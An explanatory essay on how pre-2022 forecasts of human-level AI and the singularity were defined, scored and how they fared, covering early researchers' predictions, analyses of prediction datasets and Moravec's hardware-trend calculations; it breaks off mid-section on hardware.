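# The track record of predictions of human-level AI and the singularity made before 2022, and why forecasts moved after large language models

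## What does a forecast of human-level AI predict, and how can it be scored?

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, computer scientists, futurists, survey panels and online forecasting platforms have published dates for its arrival, or for a "technological singularity" that many of them expect to follow. Many forecasters moved their dates earlier after the spread of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce language from large amounts of text. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that AI researchers' middle estimate moved thirteen years earlier between a 2022 survey and a 2023 survey.

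The forecast dates do not all refer to the same event, and a date alone is only part of a forecast. No one can judge how well the forecasters did without first resolving both problems.

### The events people forecast

The oldest target is a conversation test. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of deciding correctly after five minutes, so the machine would have to fool the interrogator in at least three games in ten. The 70 per cent is part of the predicted event, and Turing gave no probability that the event would happen by that date.

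AGI has no agreed threshold. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the threshold at the thinking ability of a well-educated adult. It uses a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results, and divides it into ten parts, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth up to 10 points. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

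*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The survey defined HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". This was deliberately stricter than the standard in an earlier survey, which required machines to perform most human professions as well as a typical human, and the paper noted that an easier standard should produce earlier dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses "HLMI" for *human-level* machine intelligence. Its definition requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

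Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same idea to jobs: for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Yet in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The FAOL respondents had just thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. Some may also have pictured employers actually replacing their staff, although the instructions were to consider only what would be feasible. The questions also differed in that only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, according to the wording in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) from AI Impacts, the research group that runs these surveys.

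*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines the singularity as the point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge took the word from a remark by John von Neumann and the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge also allowed for a singularity through computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain, so it does not strictly require HLMI. A singularity is also not guaranteed to follow HLMI. The median respondent in 2016 gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at everything within two years of HLMI. Vinge described symptoms to watch for, such as the automation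 of increasingly high-level jobs, but a judge would struggle to name the year of the singularity from them.

| Target | What has to happen | Does physical work count? | Must machines be cheaper than people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Interrogators are right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | No | No |
| AGI, economic definition | Autonomous systems outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not stated | Not stated |
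| AGI, cognitive definition | A system matches a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities | No | No |
| HLMI | Machines do every task better than human workers | Yes | Yes |
| FAOL | Machines could be built to do every occupation better than human workers | Yes | Yes |
| Singularity | Greater-than-human intelligence speeds up progress beyond what anyone can foresee | No | No |

OpenAI's language models show how far apart these definitions are. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that when interrogators played Turing's game with a person and GPT-4.5, they picked the model as the human 73% of the time if it had been instructed to play a particular human character. Without those instructions they still picked it 36% of the time, enough to clear Turing's bar. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, came fairly close to the bar with 23%. But the later GPT-5 scored only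 57% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, with no points for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. HLMI and FAOL are further off still, since no language model can wire a house by itself. Even a system that scored 100% on the scale could fall short of HLMI, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, that much the same systems are already AGI. As Johnson, a writer at their university, summarises the case, general intelligence requires breadth across many domains and real competence within them. It does not require perfection or mastery of everything, since no individual human has those, or physical ability, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. *Definitional alignment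 before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the 2025 models do not meet the psychometric standard. That standard requires parity with an educated adult across the whole range of abilities, and the models' abilities are uneven. Much of this disagreement is about where to set the threshold. If a forecast of "AGI" did not specify one, whether it counts as correct depends on the threshold the judge chooses.

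### A forecast is a curve over dates

Once a forecaster has settled on an event, a proper forecast of its timing is a probability distribution over dates. $F(t)$ is the probability that the event has happened by year $t$. It starts near 0 and never falls, but it need not reach 1, since the event may never happen. The median forecast is the year in which $F(t)$ passes 0.5.

Survey researchers cannot easily ask for a whole curve, so they ask for three points on it. They ask either for the years by which the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened (the *fixed-probabilities* framing) or for the probability that it will have happened by given dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead (the *fixed-years* framing). Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve through each person's three points and then average the curves.

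The two framings should sample the same curve, but people answer them inconsistently. Levermore (2023), a review of the 2016 survey for Rethink Priorities, quotes an example from the survey team in which respondents asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% gave a median answer of 40 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. People do not seem to have a settled curve in mind, and a published median depends partly on how the question was framed.

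A median also leaves out the spread of a forecast, which can be very large. In the 2016 survey, the median answers for FAOL were a 10% chance within 50 years, a 50% chance within 100 years and a 90% chance within 200 years. That forecast has a median of 2116, but it puts 80% of the probability between 2066 and 2216, with 10% before that range and 10% after it (or never). A forecaster who gave 2106, 2116 and 2126 for the same three probabilities would have the same median but would see almost no chance of FAOL by 2066, which the survey forecast puts at 10%.

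Averaging across people spreads the curve out further. When Grace and colleagues averaged the individual FAOL curves, the result reached a 10% probability after 20 years and 50% after 122. The early end probably comes largely from a minority who expected full automation soon. The spread of an aggregate forecast therefore combines each person's own uncertainty with the disagreement between people, and the final curve does not show how much each contributed.

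The range of dates in a forecast often extends further after the median than before it. One snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a public forecasting platform, had a median of April 2030. It put a quarter of the probability before October 2026, three and a half years earlier than the median, and a quarter after April 2038, eight years later than the median.

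### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. About 70% of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance will happen. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so one event that was given a 70% chance and didn't happen is little or no evidence of bad calibration.

The usual way to put a single number on a batch is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between probability and outcome:

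$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

Three of the forecasts that Levermore checked in February 2023 will do as an example. For a point about five and a half years after the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave:

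- 90% to an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker. It happened, so the squared gap is $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$.
- 50% to a machine folding laundry as well as a human. It had not happened: $(0.5-0)^2 = 0.25$.
- 10% to a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres. It had not happened: $(0.1-0)^2 = 0.01$.

The three squared gaps add up to 0.27, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.09. Suppose the running robot is replaced with transcribing speech as well as a typical human. The respondents gave that 10% too, but Levermore judged that it had happened, so the squared gap is $(0.1-1)^2 = 0.81$. Because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, this one change raises the score to about 0.36.

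A perfect forecaster, who gives 100% to everything that happens and 0% to everything else, scores 0. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Someone who picks probabilities at random between 0% and 100% averages about 0.33, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

The squaring has another use, which is that it rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes an event has probability $q$ but reports $p$, the score they should expect is

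$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right penalizes forecasters for reporting a probability other than the one they believe, and it is zero only when $p = q$. The second term comes from the event's own uncertainty. It is small for unlikely events, so beating 0.25 on a list of mostly unlikely events takes little skill. If only one event in ten happens, a forecaster who knows nothing else and says 10% every time will score $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$.

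Calibration is a different skill from telling likely events apart from unlikely ones. Suppose three forecasters predict the same hundred events, of which fifty happen. Ana gives every event a 50% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which events are more likely, and her Brier score is 0.25. Ben says 90% for fifty events, of which 45 happen, and 10% for the other fifty, of which 5 happen. He is as well calibrated as Ana but gets a better score, 0.09, because he can tell which events are more likely. Cleo says 70% for every event that happens and 60% for every event that doesn't. She separates the two groups perfectly, but her probabilities are so badly calibrated that she scores 0.225, only slightly better than Ana. Because the Brier score combines both skills, forecasters with similar scores, like Ana and Cleo, may need quite different corrections.

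### Forecasts whose event has not happened

This arithmetic requires an outcome $o_i$, and the most demanding targets don't have one yet. Statisticians call an observation *censored* when they know only that an event had not happened by the time they stopped looking. If a patient is still alive at the end of a drug trial, for example, we know the patient survived at least that long but not how much longer the patient will live. Forecasts of HLMI have the same problem, because we know only that HLMI has not arrived yet.

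The average curve in the 2016 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061). In December 2026 machines still cannot do every task better and more cheaply than people. This neither confirms nor refutes the forecast, which gave about a 90% chance of no HLMI by 2025, and HLMI could still come in 2035 or in 2200. An arrival in 2027 would count against the forecast but not strictly refute it, since the curve gave a little over a 10% chance of HLMI by then.

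Only one point on the forecast can be scored so far, its 10% chance of human-level AI by 2025. Human-level AI had not arrived by then, so the outcome counts as 0 and the squared error is 0.01. Every forecast with a 10% chance by 2025 gets the same score, whether its median is 2035 or 2135, so the score doesn't test the median, which is the figure most people quote. Forecasters can still be compared by the probability they gave to human-level AI not arriving by now, but this distinguishes between them only if some thought an early arrival fairly likely.

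The fact that HLMI has not yet arrived is some evidence for later dates. Someone who accepted the 2016 curve and has since learned only that HLMI did not arrive by 2025 should remove the 10% probability assigned to arrival by then and rescale the rest. The chance of HLMI by 2061 then falls from 50% to $(0.5-0.1)/0.9$, or about 44%, and the median moves slightly past 2061. Forecasts moved *earlier* after 2022, so forecasters must have been responding to something else, unless the respondents or the way they were asked had changed.

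Censoring also distorts how the record looks. A prediction of human-level AI by 2100 cannot fail until 2100, so all the failures so far come from earlier deadlines, such as 2000. Until human-level AI arrives, every deadline that passes is a miss, whether the true date is 2027 or 2300. A long list of failed early dates is therefore evidence against the people who gave them, but very little evidence about forecasters who named later ones.

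Whether a forecast is censored, meaning that the predicted event has not yet been observed, can depend on the threshold. Suppose a forecaster gave "AGI" a median of 2040. If Chen and colleagues are right that AGI already exists, that median was at least fourteen years too late. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, the same forecast remains censored until some system scores 100%.

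## What did early AI researchers and writers predict, and how did their dates turn out?

Most of the famous failed forecasts of human-level AI come from a few people writing between 1950 and 1970. Popular accounts repeat a handful of their sentences, usually out of context and sometimes with the wrong year. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found the original texts of many early forecasts, and several predict less than they are reputed to.

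### The famous dates

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky helped found AI research in the 1950s. The statistician I. J. Good came up with the idea of an "intelligence explosion", which Vinge later built on. The table lists their best-known forecasts alongside those of Turing and Vinge.

| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | Interrogators are right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Missed; language models did it in the 2020s |
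| Simon | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Missed; Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon | 1960 or 1965 | Machines are capable of "any work that a man can do" | 1980 or 1985 | Missed |
| Good | 1962 | A machine reaches the level of "the baby Newton", and science advances explosively | 1978 | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | A machine far surpasses any person intellectually ("more probable than not") | 2000 | Missed |
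| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | Missed |
| Minsky, in a quotation he denied | 1970 | A machine has the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |

Machines have since reached two of these targets, the chess title and Turing's test, but both are far narrower than human-level AI. Turing's forecast was about five minutes of typed conversation, so it is only loosely a forecast of AGI.

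Simon's sentence about "any work" is one of the most quoted early forecasts. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, while *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki page, has 1965. In the same passage, Simon argued that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. This means that even if machines can do every job, it pays to use them where their lead over people is largest and leave the rest to people. Muehlhauser therefore thinks it unclear whether Simon had anything like HLMI in mind. He has a point about cost, since HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people at everything and Simon didn't predict that. But the forecast was still wrong, because Simon wrote that machines would be technologically *capable* of all this work, and in 1985 they were nowhere near it.

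Good came closest to giving a probability distribution over dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years, if it came within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. Taken literally, this means the probability rises steeply between 1972 and 1989 to around 50% or higher, then stays almost flat, leaving a large chance of no such machine even by 2059. No such machine appeared between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 Good had dropped the condition and was predicting "c. 1994 ± 10". His central date had moved from 1979 to 1994, so the machine was still about two decades away.

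Minsky's own published statements are harder to score. In 1961, when he was 33, he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016, but the prediction can hardly be called wrong because of the word "may". By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that deadline fell in the 1990s. Old forecasts are often worded imprecisely. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* lists this first among the reasons it is hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts.

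The most extravagant prediction attributed to Minsky appeared in Brad Darrach's November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, and said it would reach genius level a few months later. Minsky denied having said this and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that Darrach described seeing things he never saw. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and imagined the robot exploring the Moon alone for months, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

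Minsky's actual views in 1970 are less clear. He later recalled agreeing with another AI pioneer, John McCarthy, that building an intelligent system might take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981. The *Life* quotation is poor evidence of what he believed, but his 1967 forecast shows that he was much too optimistic.

Vinge repeated the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like these for thirty years. To avoid a deadline that kept moving forward, he gave calendar years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He called the range still reasonable in a 2003 note, which appears in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, and kept it in a later talk, Vinge (2010), *The Technological Singularity*. He was right that the event would not occur before 2005, and the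 range does not end for another four years. Even so, *Vernor Vinge*, an entry in an anonymous online archive of failed AI predictions, marks the forecast as closed in 2023, because it uses "within thirty years" from the essay's abstract instead of the dates in the text.

### What other researchers expected

Many researchers were less optimistic than Simon and Minsky. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence, 27% answered twenty years or less, 32% between twenty and fifty years, and 42% more than fifty, according to Muehlhauser.

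Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer, fifty years, was longer than the median in almost every survey since. But the question seems to have offered only five options, with none between twenty and fifty years, so a respondent who expected AI in 35 years may have chosen fifty. If the people who answered fifty years had expectations spread evenly between twenty and fifty, the median would have been about 42 years, or 2014. That is still later than any deadline in the table from Turing, Simon or Good.

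Grace observed in 2015 that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong. The fifty-year predictions expired in 2022, so a majority have now failed, though the 42% who said more than fifty years could still be right. Respondents gave no probabilities, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the article describes the method so briefly that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Michie wrote that forecasting machine intelligence had no objective basis yet and that he could only record samples of opinion.

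Other researchers were cautious too. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, judged that the prospect of machines becoming smarter than people and starting to take over was "a long way in the future". In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of the AI methods of the day. Muehlhauser, who had expected to find it weak, concluded that it was largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) described machines as "still remote" from an intelligence as complex as human thought.

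Most early AI papers contain no forecast. Muehlhauser suggests that the sceptics among their authors may have had less reason to write about dates. He also found that optimism peaked between 1956 and about 1973, and that few experts after that discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that captured a specialist's knowledge of one narrow task. AI researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" during that boom, at a 1984 panel where senior figures warned their colleagues against promising too much again.

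### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a dataset rather than anecdotes. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled the dataset for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by searching the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950. They collected 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI or something near it.

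Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year, which he called a median estimate. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the named year if a forecaster gave it a 50% chance, and the median expert's date if the forecast came from a group. Some forecasters had dated only a partial AI or only a superintelligent one, and he left those dates unchanged because the list contained about as many of one kind as of the other. The procedure makes the forecasts comparable but discards their spread. For example, the midpoint rule reduces Vinge's 25-year window to 2017, which has passed even though his forecast has not failed.

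Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predicted dates for human-level AI were often fifty years apart. At most one date can be right, so many of those experts must be wrong by decades. Armstrong and Sotala took this as strong evidence that experts do not forecast AI well. The disagreement is a reason not to trust any one expert, but AI Impacts points out that many bad individual forecasts may still be informative in aggregate. The median of the 95 dates was 2030, so it can't be checked yet.

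Experts and non-experts also predicted similar dates. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 predictions (39%) by journalists, writers and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that both groups arrived at their dates through the same psychological process. The samples are small, though, so a few different answers would have changed the comparison. With two fewer non-expert predictions in that range, the two shares would have been almost equal, and with five more, they would have been far apart. Armstrong and Sotala also acknowledged that similar dates do not show that the two groups are equally accurate.

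Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering of expert predictions at 15 to 25 years only weak evidence that experts prefer this range. A popular explanation for the cluster is that forecasters choose such dates out of self-interest, because a date that close makes their work seem important but is too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their current careers.

It is also possible to keep saying "twenty years" honestly. Suppose a forecaster thinks that human-level AI has the same chance $h$ of arriving in every year that it has not yet arrived. The median wait $m$ then satisfies

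$$(1-h)^m = 0.5$$

If human-level AI has a constant chance of about 3.4% of arriving each year, the median wait is twenty years, and it is still twenty years after a year in which nothing happens. But a long wait should make the forecaster doubt the 3.4%, because at that rate the chance of getting from 1956 to 2026 without human-level AI is $0.5^{70/20}$, or about 9%. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1956 could reasonably say it again in 1960, but to say it in 2026 they would need new evidence that human-level AI had become more likely.

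Finally, Armstrong and Sotala compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with their dataset as a whole. The failed predictions had looked similar distances into the future, so Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent forecasts probably suffer from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects this inference because forecasts that look less far ahead can be proven wrong sooner.

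Suppose thirty people make forecasts in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, and each time ten say ten years, ten say twenty and ten say thirty. By 2012, sixty of the ninety forecasts have failed: all thirty of the ten-year forecasts, twenty of the twenty-year forecasts and ten of the thirty-year ones. Half of the failures are ten-year forecasts, although only a third of all the forecasts are. So if people had always forecast in the same way, the failed forecasts should tend to have shorter time spans than the full set. A close match would suggest that forecasters had changed their habits, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded, though with only fifteen failures in their data, it may not suggest anything.

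### Why experts might forecast AI badly

Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument holds up better than their counting. It draws on psychological research showing that experts tend to judge well when problems are predictable, come up repeatedly, can be broken into parts, and give quick feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts human-level AI is estimating the date of a one-off event involving a machine that no one has seen, and may never learn the answer. Armstrong and Sotala found only one condition on their list that clearly favours AI forecasters, which is that people expect them to make some errors.

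Forecasters can make their predictions more reliable by splitting the problem into parts, building a model they can test against data, or making interim predictions. Some did, but Armstrong and Sotala found that a surprisingly large number did not, and that some openly relied on their feelings.

Armstrong and Sotala also separated "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes from enough money and hard work, and people predict it fairly well, as when a studio estimates a video game's release date. Insight means new ideas, and they doubted that anyone could give useful dates for those. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. They took its age as a hint that it was probably not about to be solved. Human-level AI is even harder to date, because no one can say in advance which insights are missing. Forecasters who treat AI as grind,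 for example by calculating when computers will match the brain's processing power, first have to show that it needs no new insights. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step.

### The AI Impacts reanalysis

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cut the 95 entries to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results listed as single predictions, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. It also added a few that the original search missed.

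AI Impacts also dated the statements differently, recording the earliest year by which each one implied that AI was more likely than not. Armstrong's midpoint rule can place predictions of AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, even though the people making them probably mean much the same. The median on AI Impacts' measure was 2037, while Armstrong's rule still gave 2030 for the revised list.

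Forecasts made before and after 2000 put AI about the same number of years away. For any given number of years ahead, the share of forecasters who expected AI by then differed by at most about 15 percentage points between the two periods, which could easily be chance. AI Impacts counts this mildly against the forecasters, because people who respond to evidence should not keep predicting the same wait as the evidence changes. But most of the 65 predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they are a weak test of whether forecasting habits changed over the long run.

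All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than thirty years away, while the median for the whole set was thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would do so is $0.5^6$, or 1.6%. The early public forecasters therefore seem to have been more optimistic than later ones.

AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys of similar people. The surveys' median dates were later, by a very rough estimate of a decade. Three of the seven surveys had later medians than the matching statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years. One had a median two years earlier, and the other three fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts the gap at less than a decade.

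Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers who worked specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The AGI researchers may know more about the subject, but AI Impacts suggests that people who think AGI is feasible soon are also more likely to choose to work on it, in which case some of their optimism would predate their expertise.

### Do people predict AI just before their own deaths?

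The Maes-Garreau law is the claim that people predict exciting technologies will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time for them to benefit. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named it in 2007 after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes had looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would transfer their minds into computers, and each predicted date matched the year the forecaster would turn seventy. Kelly reported that nobody kept the data.

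Forecasts of human-level AI do not fit the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict a technology will arrive near the end of their own lifetimes. Armstrong and Sotala estimated life expectancy for the forecasters behind 55 predictions and found that only 12 of the predictions (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

AI Impacts tested the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, by comparing forecasters' ages with their predicted waiting times. If the law held, a thirty-year-old would predict AI in about fifty years and a sixty-year-old in about twenty, so the correlation would be close to −1. In the dataset it was −0.017, practically zero. Young and old forecasters predicted similar waiting times, so older ones more often gave dates they were unlikely to live to see.

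This doesn't rule out other forms of wishful thinking or show that Maes was wrong about her own group. Mind uploading or a singularity might directly save a person from death. There is no such prospect with human-level AI alone, so the motive for wishful thinking about it is weaker.

### How far memorable quotations distort the record

Part of the distortion comes from how people collect predictions. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list that includes Simon's chess forecast, is designed to include only forecasts that came true later than predicted or not at all. Because it excludes Shannon and the 42% in Michie's poll, it can't show what share of forecasters were too optimistic, however many entries it has.

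Systematic searches for predictions can miss people who expect AI later. AI Impacts gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. A search will record the predictions of those who expect AI before 2050, because they will mention it, but those who expect it later have no reason to bring it up. Bets can cause the same bias. An early version of the MIRI dataset included Ray Kurzweil's side of a bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but left out Mitchell Kapor, who had bet against it.

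The dataset also comes mostly from a few groups of people. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A search that started from the machine learning community might have found quite different forecasts, and there were many more to find. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018.

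AI Impacts' estimate of less than ten years suggests that the distortion is modest for recent decades, but it looks larger for the early period. All six pre-1980 statements put AI less than thirty years away. At most 59% of respondents to Michie's poll could have agreed, even if everyone in the middle group meant less than thirty years. At that rate, six respondents picked at random would all have given such early dates only about 4% of the time ($0.59^6$).

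Besides selection, timing could also explain that gap. Michie's respondents answered in 1972, after about sixteen years of AI research had failed to produce anything close to human intelligence, and several of the famous statements were a decade older. Some of the respondents might well have made predictions like Simon's if asked in 1960. No poll of the field from that early is known, so there is no way to tell how many of Simon's colleagues shared his view when he published it.

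## How were dates derived from trends in computing power, and how have they held up?

Few early forecasters showed how they arrived at their dates. From the 1970s, some began to calculate them. They estimated the brain's computing power, used the decades-long fall in the price of computation to project when a machine that powerful would become affordable, and expected human-level AI around that time.

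### The calculation

The forecaster needs an estimate of the computation a brain performs each second ($R$), the amount that a chosen sum of money buys in a starting year $t_0$ ($A$), and the time that amount takes to double ($d$). The two meet in the year

$$T = t_0 + d \times \log_2\left(\frac{R}{A}\right)$$

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. A thousandfold increase in computing power takes about ten doublings, and a millionfold increase takes about twenty.

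Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published the best-known version in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do some of the same work. The retina makes about ten million detections of edges and motion per second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS.

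Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. He rated Deep Blue, which had just beaten Garry Kasparov, at 3 million MIPS for chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. This check is weak because Moravec had no separate evidence for the fraction Kasparov used.

He then chose a price. In his view nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to do what any person can do, so humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, put personal computers at just over 100 MIPS in 1997. Those machines cost a few thousand dollars, so 100 MIPS is a generous figure for what $1,000 bought, and correcting it would add a doubling or two. Without that correction, the gap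 is a factor of a million, or 19.9 doublings:

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Year the lines cross |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Moravec, for the late 1990s | 2017 |
| 18 months | Moravec, for the 1980s | 2027 |
| 2 years | Moravec, for the decades after the war | 2037 |

Moravec wrote that if progress continued at its current rate, the required computing power would arrive in the 2020s and reach home computers "before 2030". His own figure for that rate gives an earlier date, so in effect he sensibly allowed for some slowing. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) measured average growth in computer performance of 55% a year between 1940 and 2001, a doubling about every 19 months. At that rate, computers would reach the required power in 2028 or 2029.

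The predicted date is less sensitive to the brain estimate. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Moravec thought, the machine needs 3.3 more doublings, which take five years at 18 months each. But the estimate could be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. In comments the journal published on the paper, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would cut the requirement to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg wrote that it would raise the requirement, apparently by mistake.) He also counted signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS. With a doubling time of 18 months, the lowest of these figures gives 2017 and the highest gives 2037. Moravec defended his use of volume by arguing that evolution can build one large neuron or two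 small ones with the same resources, so he expected computation to track the amount of tissue.

The budget matters just as much. Someone willing to spend a million times more than $1,000 can have the same machine twenty doublings earlier. Moravec's own dates show how much depends on this, as he described in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004):

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | Who would pay | Expected date |
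|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A programme like those of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | The buyer of a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | The buyer of a $1,000 computer | 2020s |

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec still thought human equivalence possible "perhaps by the next decade". Over the following twenty years, his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose a hundredfold, and the budget he assumed fell from billions of dollars to $1,000. His date moved because he changed these two assumptions, while computers kept improving much as he expected.

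Like Moravec, Bostrom (1998) compared brains with computer hardware in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

### Hardware that arrived without the robots

Computing power matters for a forecast of AI only if a lack of it has held AI back, and Moravec argued that it had. In robot vision, 1 MIPS had been enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to track a patch of grey and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Yet from 1960 to 1990 the typical AI researcher had a computer of about 1 MIPS, because budgets shrank as fast as machines improved. In his view, AI had disappointed people for thirty years because its programs ran on computers with about as much power as an insect's brain.

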